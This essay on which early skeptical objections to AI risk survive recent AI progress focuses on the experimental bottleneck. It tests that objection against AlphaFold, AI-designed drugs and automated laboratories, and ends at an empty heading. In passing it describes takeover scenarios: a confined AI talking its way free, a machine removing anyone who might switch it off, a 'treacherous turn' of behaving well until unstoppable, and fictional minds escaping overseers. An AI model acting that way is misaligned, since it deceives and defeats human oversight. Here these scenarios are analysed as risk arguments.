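# Early skeptical arguments about AI risk that survived advances in AI

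## The case for AI risk before 2015 and the objections to it

The case for AI risk is that people may build machines more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them, leading to catastrophe and possibly human extinction. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades afterwards, most discussion of it took place outside universities. The fullest statement before 2015 was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to a system that far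 exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Skeptics were objecting to the case for AI risk well before 2015. Some held that no machine could think as people do, and others that such machines were possible but very far away. Skeptics also made less famous objections, granting that a very capable machine might arrive but arguing that it would be limited because it would have to wait for experiments, lack skilled hands, depend on factories and power stations that people run, or gain less and less from extra intelligence. Some also doubted that it would have goals at all. Advances in AI have weakened the claims that thinking machines were impossible or remote. People still use the other objections, but it is less clear whether those have lasted because they are right or because little has happened yet that could prove them wrong.

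### The argument in five premises

Writers have cut the argument up in different ways. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) has three theses: that an explosion in intelligence will occur, that its products will be unfriendly, and that it is inevitable. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the explosion part into numbered premises, so that opponents would have to name the one they denied and accept the cost of denying it. The same treatment of the whole case gives five:

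1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence.
2. Once they do, they may improve themselves quickly.
3. Great intelligence gives great power over the world.
4. A system of this kind would pursue goals.
5. Its goals may conflict with human ones.

If all five hold, a machine that bears nobody any malice could still do enormous harm, and people might be unable to stop it.

Chalmers relied mainly on two arguments that machines can exceed human intelligence. The first is that the brain appears to be a physical machine, and a close enough simulation of a machine reproduces what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to do it faster. Neither argument implies a date, and the leading proponents did not, on the whole, claim that human-level AI was imminent. Chalmers would have been surprised to see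 it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The expert surveys that Bostrom collected gave median estimates of a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075 for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to later dates.

The second premise comes from Good, who argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity will design better machines than people can. Its successors will do the same, leading to rapid growth in AI capability, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He still thought human survival depended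 on building the machine early, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's AI systems.

Chalmers identified a gap in Good's reasoning, which doesn't establish how much better each successor will be. The argument needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, capability passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, capability keeps improving but never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. In both cases smarter machines build still smarter machines, but only the first is an explosion, and no one in 2010 had measurements to show which was closer to the truth.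 Chalmers found the proportionality thesis plausible, partly because small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design, but he regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument.

An even more basic objection was that nobody had defined what was supposed to be growing. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained that he would not define AI or its more advanced successors. The published paper defines them by comparison with average and exceptional humans, and also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only some ability, most obviously programming, that helps its possessor build systems with more of the same ability. That fixes the problem of definition, but if programming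 skill is what grows, someone still has to show that skill in science, war or politics grows with it, which Chalmers called a substantive open question.

That question belongs to the third premise, that intelligence gives power, which the early literature supported largely by analogy. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared humans facing such a machine to rabbits and chimpanzees facing humans. He also doubted that anyone could keep the machine confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house, with only a thin channel of data to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who Vinge thought would surely come up with "helpful advice" over time that happened to set them free. Bostrom's book has a more formal notion, a decisive strategic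 advantage, which is a lead so large that any attempt to stop the system fails. But the rabbit comparison leaves out that humans overpowered other animals with hands, tools and culture accumulated over thousands of generations, as well as with brains.

The last two premises concern motivation. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage, and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom (2012) split the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The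 instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because staying in existence, keeping one's goals, and controlling more resources help with nearly any project. The pi-calculating machine would have a reason to turn as much matter as it could into computers and to remove anyone who might switch it off.

Bostrom attached conditions to this that popular versions often omit. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to gather and use resources, or if it is surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Both theses also describe what an agent would do if it had final goals and pursued them competently, but they do not establish that an advanced AI will be such an agent. Chalmers attributed goals to future AI as a working assumption, and conceded that doing so might be a sort of anthropomorphism.

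Bostrom thought that, given the stakes, even a moderately small probability of the whole chain occurring would justify the utmost seriousness. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that a reasonable person could assign a probability of anywhere from 10% to 90% to the step from human-level machines to rapid self-improvement, and from 20% to 90% to the step from there to a transformed world. Multiplying these gives a probability of 2% to 81% that both steps happen, given human-level machines. Nielsen didn't go above 90% on self-improvement because there might be some bottleneck that nobody yet understands.

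### What each kind of objection denies

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel advised the Singularity Institute, then the main organization warning about superintelligence, but disagreed with it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he reconstructed the institute's argument and said that it made sense if one accepted the premises, which he did not. Most of the early objections also accept the reasoning but reject a premise. They reject different premises, so different evidence could count against each of them.

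A ceiling claim is the claim that machines can never reach a given ability. It denies the first premise, so if it is true, the argument fails regardless of the other premises. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argued that no computation could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that Penrose still regarded the brain as a physical mechanism that uses unusual quantum processes, so engineers might build an artificial system that uses them too.

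Skeptics who made remoteness claims accepted the first premise as a statement about what is possible but denied that it was urgent. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might build superintelligent AI within a century. He thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and in any case no reason to neglect war, poverty, disease and climate change. Because this argument is about where attention should go now, it loses force as the date comes closer, even if nobody finds a mistake in it.

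Bottleneck arguments are claims that something other than intelligence limits how fast or how far an AI can act. They are objections to the idea that self-improvement will be quick, to the idea that intelligence translates into power, or to both. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, made an early one. According to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), Moore held in 2008 that a machine able to improve itself repeatedly would need much more than "just the intellectual capability". Kevin Kelly also makes a bottleneck argument in his essay "Thinkism", where he argues that thought cannot replace experiments.

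A bottleneck can be real and still leave the conclusion of the risk argument more or less intact, depending on how much it slows progress and how long it lasts. Chalmers quotes a 1996 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of the risk argument, in which computer speed doubles for every two years of work as the designers experience it. When the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. (Physics rules that out, as Chalmers pointed out, and Yudkowsky later gave up the estimate.) If each doubling also requires a year of factory construction that faster thinking cannot shorten, the intervals become three years, two years, eighteen months and fifteen months, and they approach one year instead of zero. Speed no longer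 becomes infinite at year four, but the machine still ends up doubling its speed about once a year, which few people would find reassuring.

Doubts about agency challenge the fourth premise, that the system would pursue goals. One version was the proposal to build tool AI, meaning systems that answer or advise but do not pursue goals by acting in the world. Another came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks observed that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, does nothing to give a machine "intent" or overarching goals, and that a malevolent AI would need both intent and a grasp of human motives. Malevolent AI is too easy a target, because Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued that an indifferent machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous. But Brooks's doubt about where a machine's goals would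 come from applies to an indifferent machine too.

Brooks's Robohub essay also shows why these objections need separate grades. Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, predicted that AI would have at best the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and listed hands more dexterous than people's among the requirements for a dangerous machine. The essay thus contains a remoteness claim, a doubt about agency and a bottleneck argument. Evidence that the timetable was badly wrong would not settle whether a dangerous machine needs such hands.

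Some critics disputed the fifth premise because they expected very intelligent machines to become ethical automatically. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's version allows for the existence of moral truths. Even if a fully rational being would feel bound by them, a machine could be extremely good at prediction and planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires.

### What AI can do in December 2026

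The leading AI models of December 2026 work as agents. Given an aim in ordinary language, they plan, use software and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. The next day it was certified as correct by the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. At the leading AI companies, models write most of the code and do a growing share of the research under human supervision, so AI is already helping to make better AI. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect. AI is further behind in physical work.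 The AI100 study lists embodied AI, which acts in the world through a body, among the field's open grand challenges, according to a November 2026 notice on Robohub. No system is yet a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Three senses of "survived"

An objection from 2010 might have survived these advances in the sense that nobody has refuted it, or in the stronger sense that later evidence supports it. It might also have survived in the sense that a government, a laboratory or a funder would still act differently depending on whether it is true. Objections survive in one sense but not another more often than one might expect.

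The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could reproduce everything a person does and still understand nothing. Because he assumed this performance from the start, no machine's success or failure could be evidence for or against his argument. Chalmers set it aside in a sentence or two by defining intelligence as behavior, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. Philosophers of mind still debate Searle's argument, but it has almost no bearing on whether to regulate data centers.

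An objection can also be well supported but make no practical difference. Chalmers acknowledged that feedback loops in nature usually run out of energy or some other resource, and that there is every reason to think an intelligence explosion eventually would too. But he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of machines smarter than people, so this limit would apply too late to help humans.

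The reverse case, an argument that is relevant but hard to test, is probably the most common among bottleneck arguments. Suppose a superintelligent machine would still need years of laboratory work to develop a new weapon. People would then have years to notice and respond, which matters a great deal to anyone planning safeguards now. But no superintelligent machine exists, and today's systems can provide only indirect evidence about what one could do. This relevance also depends on who is asking. A five-year delay matters to a team that could use the time to build defenses, but not to someone who wants to know whether the catastrophe is possible at all.

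An objection earns more credit when it has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Few of the early objections came with such a test. Vinge provided one in his essay by describing what people would observe if his own forecast was wrong. He said hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Hardware kept improving, so this version of the bottleneck argument failed. Vinge also dated his positive forecast, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

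The argument for AI risk is also hard to test. Bostrom, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because cooperation serves it best, and stops once nobody can resist it. In his story, engineers draw the wrong conclusion from years of data in which smarter systems were also safer. If that is possible, good behavior by today's models is weak evidence against the danger, since a dangerous system might behave the same way. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it gives the risk argument some of the same protection from evidence that its critics' arguments have, unless researchers can find tests that a scheming machine would fail while it is still weak.

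## Can thinking replace experiments?

The most direct bottleneck argument concerns the experimental bottleneck, which exists because people and machines can learn some facts only by trying things in the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. Kelly saw nothing in physics or in the human mind that would prevent a machine as smart as people. He thought a smarter one was probable and accepted that it might arrive long before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it did.

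His target was a scenario from the Singularity Institute. A smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a matter of hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that one only has to think about a problem smartly enough to solve it. His argument against it has two premises and a conclusion:

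1. Nobody, however intelligent, can deduce certain important facts from the data that exist now.
2. Collecting the missing data takes experiments, and experiments on cells, bodies and materials run at their own pace.
3. Faster thinking therefore does not bring proportionally faster discovery.

Kelly's example for the first premise is aging. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading the whole scientific literature, because it lacks the necessary observations. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He anticipated the reply that a machine could simulate cells instead of growing them. A simulation can run as fast as the computer allows, but someone has to check it against real cells, and nobody can speed up their metabolism.

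The essay draws two conclusions from this, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that discoveries will not come in the minute, hour, day or year after a smarter-than-human AI appears, although Kelly hoped that AI would speed discovery up significantly. The stronger, in his opening line, is that readers needn't worry about the singularity in their lifetimes. The premises support only the weaker conclusion. They imply some delay but contain no estimate of its length, and a delay could last more than a year and still be much shorter than a lifetime. Calendar time limits how quickly a laboratory can finish a series of experiments when each depends on the result of the last, but the number of experiments that can run in parallel depends on money and equipment instead.

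### How much a better reasoner could learn from the same data

Four months before Kelly's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a short story that argues against its first premise. In *That Alien Message* (2008), people on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 see stars brighten and dim, one flicker per second. The flickers form a picture of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Another picture comes ten years later, and then another. By the fourth, physicists have little left to learn about how objects move in the universe the pictures show, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

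Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly about probabilities, watching through a webcam, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, that a repeated message adds nothing, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. But he argued that people who hear that a limit exists tend to assume it lies close to human performance. The arithmetic supports him on this point, since 20 ideally informative bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

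The webcam frames carry almost no information about whether general relativity or Newton's theory is right. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can register. A perfect reasoner might think of relativity, and might even favor it for its elegance, but could not confirm it from the apple. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis. Astronomers got better evidence in 1919 by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse.

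The two essays therefore disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about which hypotheses a reasoner could think of, while Kelly's is about which ones it could know to be true. They do disagree about how much unused information is in the data people have already collected, and that amount could easily differ between aging, chemistry and particle physics.

The end of Yudkowsky's story also depends on experiments. The humans escape the aliens' control in much the way the Singularity Institute described, by ordering the equivalent of proteins from laboratories and persuading someone to mix the vials. They live through half a billion years in three alien days, which makes them roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. The century they spend on the folding problem lasts about a twentieth of a second for the aliens. Such speed makes thinking time negligible, but it doesn't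 explain why the molecules work on the first attempt, which the story assumes.

### The arithmetic of faster thinking

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard way to calculate what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the original time speeds up by a factor *s*, and the rest stays as it was, then the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

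Suppose a research project takes ten years, three of them spent thinking and seven on experiments. Thinking ten times as fast reduces the total to 7.3 years, so the project runs 1.37 times as fast. With infinitely fast thinking, it takes seven years and runs 1.43 times as fast. Nearly all the available gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

This calculation, usually known as Amdahl's law, treats the seven years of experiments as fixed. In real research, much of that time is spent on things that don't work. Suppose researchers run one-year trials one after another until one succeeds, and each has a one-in-seven chance of success, so the trials take seven years on average. Better thinking could then raise the chance of success as well as shorten the gaps between trials. The table gives average times.

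| Change | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 1.37 |
| Thinking is instant | 0 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Instant, and chance of success doubles | 0 | 3.5 | 2.86 |
| Instant, and half of trials succeed | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Instant, and the first trial always succeeds | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In this example, choosing better experiments matters far more than thinking faster. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes how AI might improve that choice. Even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could manage, and so help design a better next experiment.

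The speed-up stays at 1.43 if the project needs a single seven-year experiment, such as a study of whether a drug delays dementia, because there are no failed trials to remove. Researchers also often learn what would work from failures. A machine can skip a failed trial only if the information needed to predict the failure already exists somewhere, which leads back to the disagreement between Kelly and Yudkowsky.

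### AlphaFold

Protein folding is the hardest case for Kelly because it was one of the feats in the scenario he ridiculed. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades the reliable way to learn that shape was to measure it, often by growing a crystal and firing X-rays at it, which could take months or years. In a 2020 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The organizers withheld the measured structures until the predictions were in, so a program that had only memorized known proteins would probably have failed. According to Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026), AlphaFold has since predicted over 200 million structures, which 3.3 million people have used.

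AlphaFold learned from data, as Manyika explains, rather than simulating the physics of folding. It used two kinds of data. The first was the gene sequences of related proteins in many species. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one part often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. Biologists knew about these clues but could not turn them into accurate structures, so this part of AlphaFold's success fits Yudkowsky's claim that people leave a great deal of information unused.

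Experimental data fits Kelly's view just as well. AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. Its predictions made a great many new measurements unnecessary, but they depended on half a century of laboratory measurements. Aging research has no comparable archive of treatments that lengthened human lives, and creating one would take about a human lifetime.

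Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), counts protein folding among the "root node" bottlenecks of science, meaning problems whose solution opens the way to many others. That may be right, but the self-assembling nanotechnology that the Singularity Institute's scenario expected two days later has not followed, and a program with no general intelligence completed the step that was supposed to need a superintelligence. This is some support for Kelly, although it can't show what a superintelligence would have done with the same structures.

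AI has also moved from predicting proteins to designing them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which the company's model matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic notes in the same post that checking results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in the fields where AI has advanced fastest. A binder that attaches to its target in a test tube may still do nothing useful in a patient.

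### AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib is one of the clearest examples of a drug that AI helped to create from the start. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico went from the target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months and announced the candidate in early 2021.

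The first randomized trial in patients was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew who got which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters among the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, the margins of error overlap, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

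Insilico took a year and a half to design the molecule, and more than four years passed between the announcement of the candidate and the publication of the trial. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved only a year and a half out of roughly six, which is close to what Amdahl's law predicts, and the drug would still have needed larger trials.

If AI also reduces failures, AI-discovered drugs should succeed more often in trials. Drug trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in many patients. In a 2024 article in *Drug Discovery Today*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in trials up to the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% had succeeded in phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40% had succeeded in phase 2, which is close to the average,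 though only ten drugs had got that far.

If the pattern holds for more drugs, the available data could explain it. Chemists have decades of data on what makes a molecule toxic or hard for the body to absorb, and AI can learn from it before phase 1. Phase 2 depends on whether blocking a particular target helps people with a particular disease, and for a new target nobody has that data. AI would then remove the failures that existing data could predict and leave the rest, as Kelly's first premise implies. Ten drugs are too few to establish this. The cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, according to OpenAI, even as computers improved enormously, so faster calculation has evidently not been enough to make drug development cheap.

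### Amodei's limiting factors

Some of the people who expect the most from AI accept a version of Kelly's argument. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of something, to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what else is in short supply when intelligence is plentiful. Marginal Revolution reproduced the passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

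*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarizes the five limiting factors he named. Experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody can generate instantly. Some systems are so intrinsically complex that even a very intelligent observer may gain little by studying them harder. People may resist a change, or a process may require them. Physical laws set absolute limits.

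The first two of these are nearly the same as Kelly's premises, but Amodei drew a very different forecast from them. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and expected it to find ways around many of the obstacles over time. In the example above, a tenfold speed-up required every first trial to succeed. Amodei's forecast therefore requires more than fast thinking: it also needs better experiments, many experiments at once, or new methods that give the same information sooner. This is possible, since today's slowest method may not be the only one.

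Amodei's later statements keep the same general picture but are more optimistic about clinical trials. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the 2024 essay's definition of powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei guessed that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs.

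More effective drugs should make trials somewhat faster, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and doctors can recruit them sooner. But a larger effect does not make slow outcomes arrive much earlier. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a blood test, and researchers first have to show that this sign predicts survival. Teslo argues more broadly in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress today. If that is true of trials, a better molecule would not remove most of the obstacles.

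### Are ideas piling up faster than scientists can test them?

If Kelly was right, AI that speeds up thinking should leave scientists with more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined this using about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, as Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

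Checking AI's work takes up part of the time it frees. Scientists who reported a net saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), and nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of that time on verification. In some fields, checking a prediction means doing the experiment. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, Hall notes, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and try it in a living system.

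The survey fits Kelly's argument, but it is a fairly weak test of it. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and asked for their impressions of change instead of counting experiments. Discovery could have sped up even as the backlog grew, if scientists were testing more ideas than before but thinking of new ones even faster. Many of the ideas in the backlog could also be poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

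Codreanu also pointed out that computational fields can test ideas entirely on computers, so Kelly's argument should apply to them much less. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by economists at Anthropic, analyzes about 207,000 research sessions and models what would happen if AI did all the non-physical work. With research budgets held constant, output would rise 15 to 16 times in the most computational fields but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). Researchers in those laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. By Amdahl's law alone, that share would limit the gain to 2.5 times, so Anthropic's model presumably allows some of the savings to pay for more laboratory work.

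These are projections, and they leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials. For AI's current abilities, assuming scientists adopt it widely, the same model gives a gain of 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. The projections also assume the physical work still needs people, which automated laboratories could change. Because they do not fully account for the quality of hypotheses, they are closer to the "thinking is instant" row of the table than to the rows below it.

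Scientists have so far used AI mostly for tasks other than deciding what to test. Radar Digital puts generating ideas and hypotheses at 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average academic's scientific messages to ChatGPT. So most of the evidence on AI in science is about faster thinking, where Kelly's argument is strongest, and much less is about choosing better experiments.

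Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems that propose experiments, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Both did in hours the reading and interpretation that would typically take a research team weeks or months, and Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that as such systems spread, the problem will become choosing which ideas to test, based on how plausible each idea is, how much testing it would cost, and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Human experts still chose which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

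A fall in the failure rate would not by itself prove that AI had improved these choices. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and safer projects fail less often partly because they are less ambitious. A fair test would compare questions of similar difficulty. Phase 2 trials of drugs with new targets come fairly close to that. A success rate well above 40% across several dozen of them would be better evidence against Kelly than any number of extra hypotheses.

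## What self-driving laboratories show

In its projections for laboratory science, Anthropic assumes that people will keep doing the physical work. In a self-driving laboratory, machines do most of that work, and software uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. These laboratories provide fairly direct evidence on Kelly's argument that thinking can't replace experiments, because they speed up the work around an experiment without making cells grow or chemicals react any faster.

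People who believe in the experimental bottleneck should expect a self-driving laboratory to be fast only where experiments are short, and to need a great many experiments however well the software chooses them. People who doubt the bottleneck should expect good choices and round-the-clock work to turn years of research into weeks in most fields.

### How the loop works

Chemists had equipment that adjusted its own reaction conditions as early as the 1970s, according to *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), and the basic cycle has changed little since. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle. Software uses a model of what is known so far to select one or more experiments. Machines then prepare the samples, run the reaction and measure the results. The software updates its model with the measurements and selects again.

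A common method for choosing the next experiment is Bayesian optimization. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives two numbers for every experiment that nobody has tried yet: a predicted result, and the uncertainty around that prediction. It then picks the experiment with the best combination of the two. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield, and the best result so far is 62%, at 70°C. The model might give these figures for three other temperatures:

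| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 60% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 75°C | 64% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| 100°C | 58% | 12 points | 3.1 points |

The expected improvement is the average amount by which the new result would beat the record, counting any result below the record as zero. If *m* is the predicted yield, *s* the uncertainty and *b* the best result so far, and if the errors follow a bell curve, it equals

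(*m* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*m* − *b*)/*s*,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve. The software tries 100°C first, although it predicts a lower yield there than at 75°C, because it knows so little about high temperatures that there is a 37% chance of beating the record, perhaps by a lot. If the yield at 100°C turns out to be only 40%, the model lowers its predictions for similar temperatures, and 75°C becomes the best choice.

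A chemist could do this by eye with one variable. With ten variables and five settings for each, there are nearly ten million combinations, and a laboratory can try only a tiny share of them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller rule that adds a bonus for information and subtracts the cost and risk of each experiment. If a test at 100°C cost more than a test at 75°C, and the difference were equivalent to one point of yield, the software would start with 75°C instead.

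### The delays that automation removes

Suppose a biologist repeats an experiment in which the samples must incubate for 20 hours. Preparing, measuring and analyzing the samples takes 12 hours of work, and the samples sit for another 40 hours waiting for someone to come in, so each round takes 72 hours. An automated laboratory that cuts the work to four hours and eliminates the waiting finishes a round in 24 hours, three times as fast. Even perfect planning and instant handling could not shorten a round to less than 20 hours. If the experiment is a battery test that lasts 30 days, the same savings shorten each round by only about 6%, from 772 hours to 724.

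A laboratory can partly make up for slow rounds by running more experiments in each one. But experiments in the same round can't be chosen using each other's results, so a thousand tests in one round usually yield less information than a thousand spread over twenty rounds.

### Adam and the mobile robot chemist

Wik (2026) writes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the computer scientist Ross King was the first to develop the idea of a general-purpose robot scientist. King's first robot, Adam, studied yeast. In a 2009 article in *Science*, King and colleagues described how Adam formed and tested 20 hypotheses about which genes carry the instructions for 13 enzymes. The experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses, and the researchers checked some of the conclusions by hand. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each could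 last up to five days because yeast takes time to grow. Someone who believes in the bottleneck would expect automation to multiply the number of experiments in this way without shortening each one.

In September 2026 King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden described a much more capable system, which also works on yeast. It combines language models with automated reasoning, and Wik reports that it can identify promising questions in the yeast genome and earlier studies, recommend experiments, and revise its hypotheses when the results come in. King still considers human scientists essential for setting research priorities. Such a system can investigate a much wider range of questions than it could seventeen years earlier, but its experiments still have to wait for the yeast to grow.

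People who doubt the bottleneck can also cite a robot at the University of Liverpool, a robotic arm on a mobile base that used the instruments around a laboratory. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, its builders described how it spent eight days looking for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. It ran 688 experiments, using Bayesian optimization to search a space of ten variables, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. A person working by hand would have needed months. The robot tried only a minute fraction of the possible mixtures, so good choices replaced a great many experiments. But people had already narrowed the problem to ten variables and one number to maximize, and each test was short.

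### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

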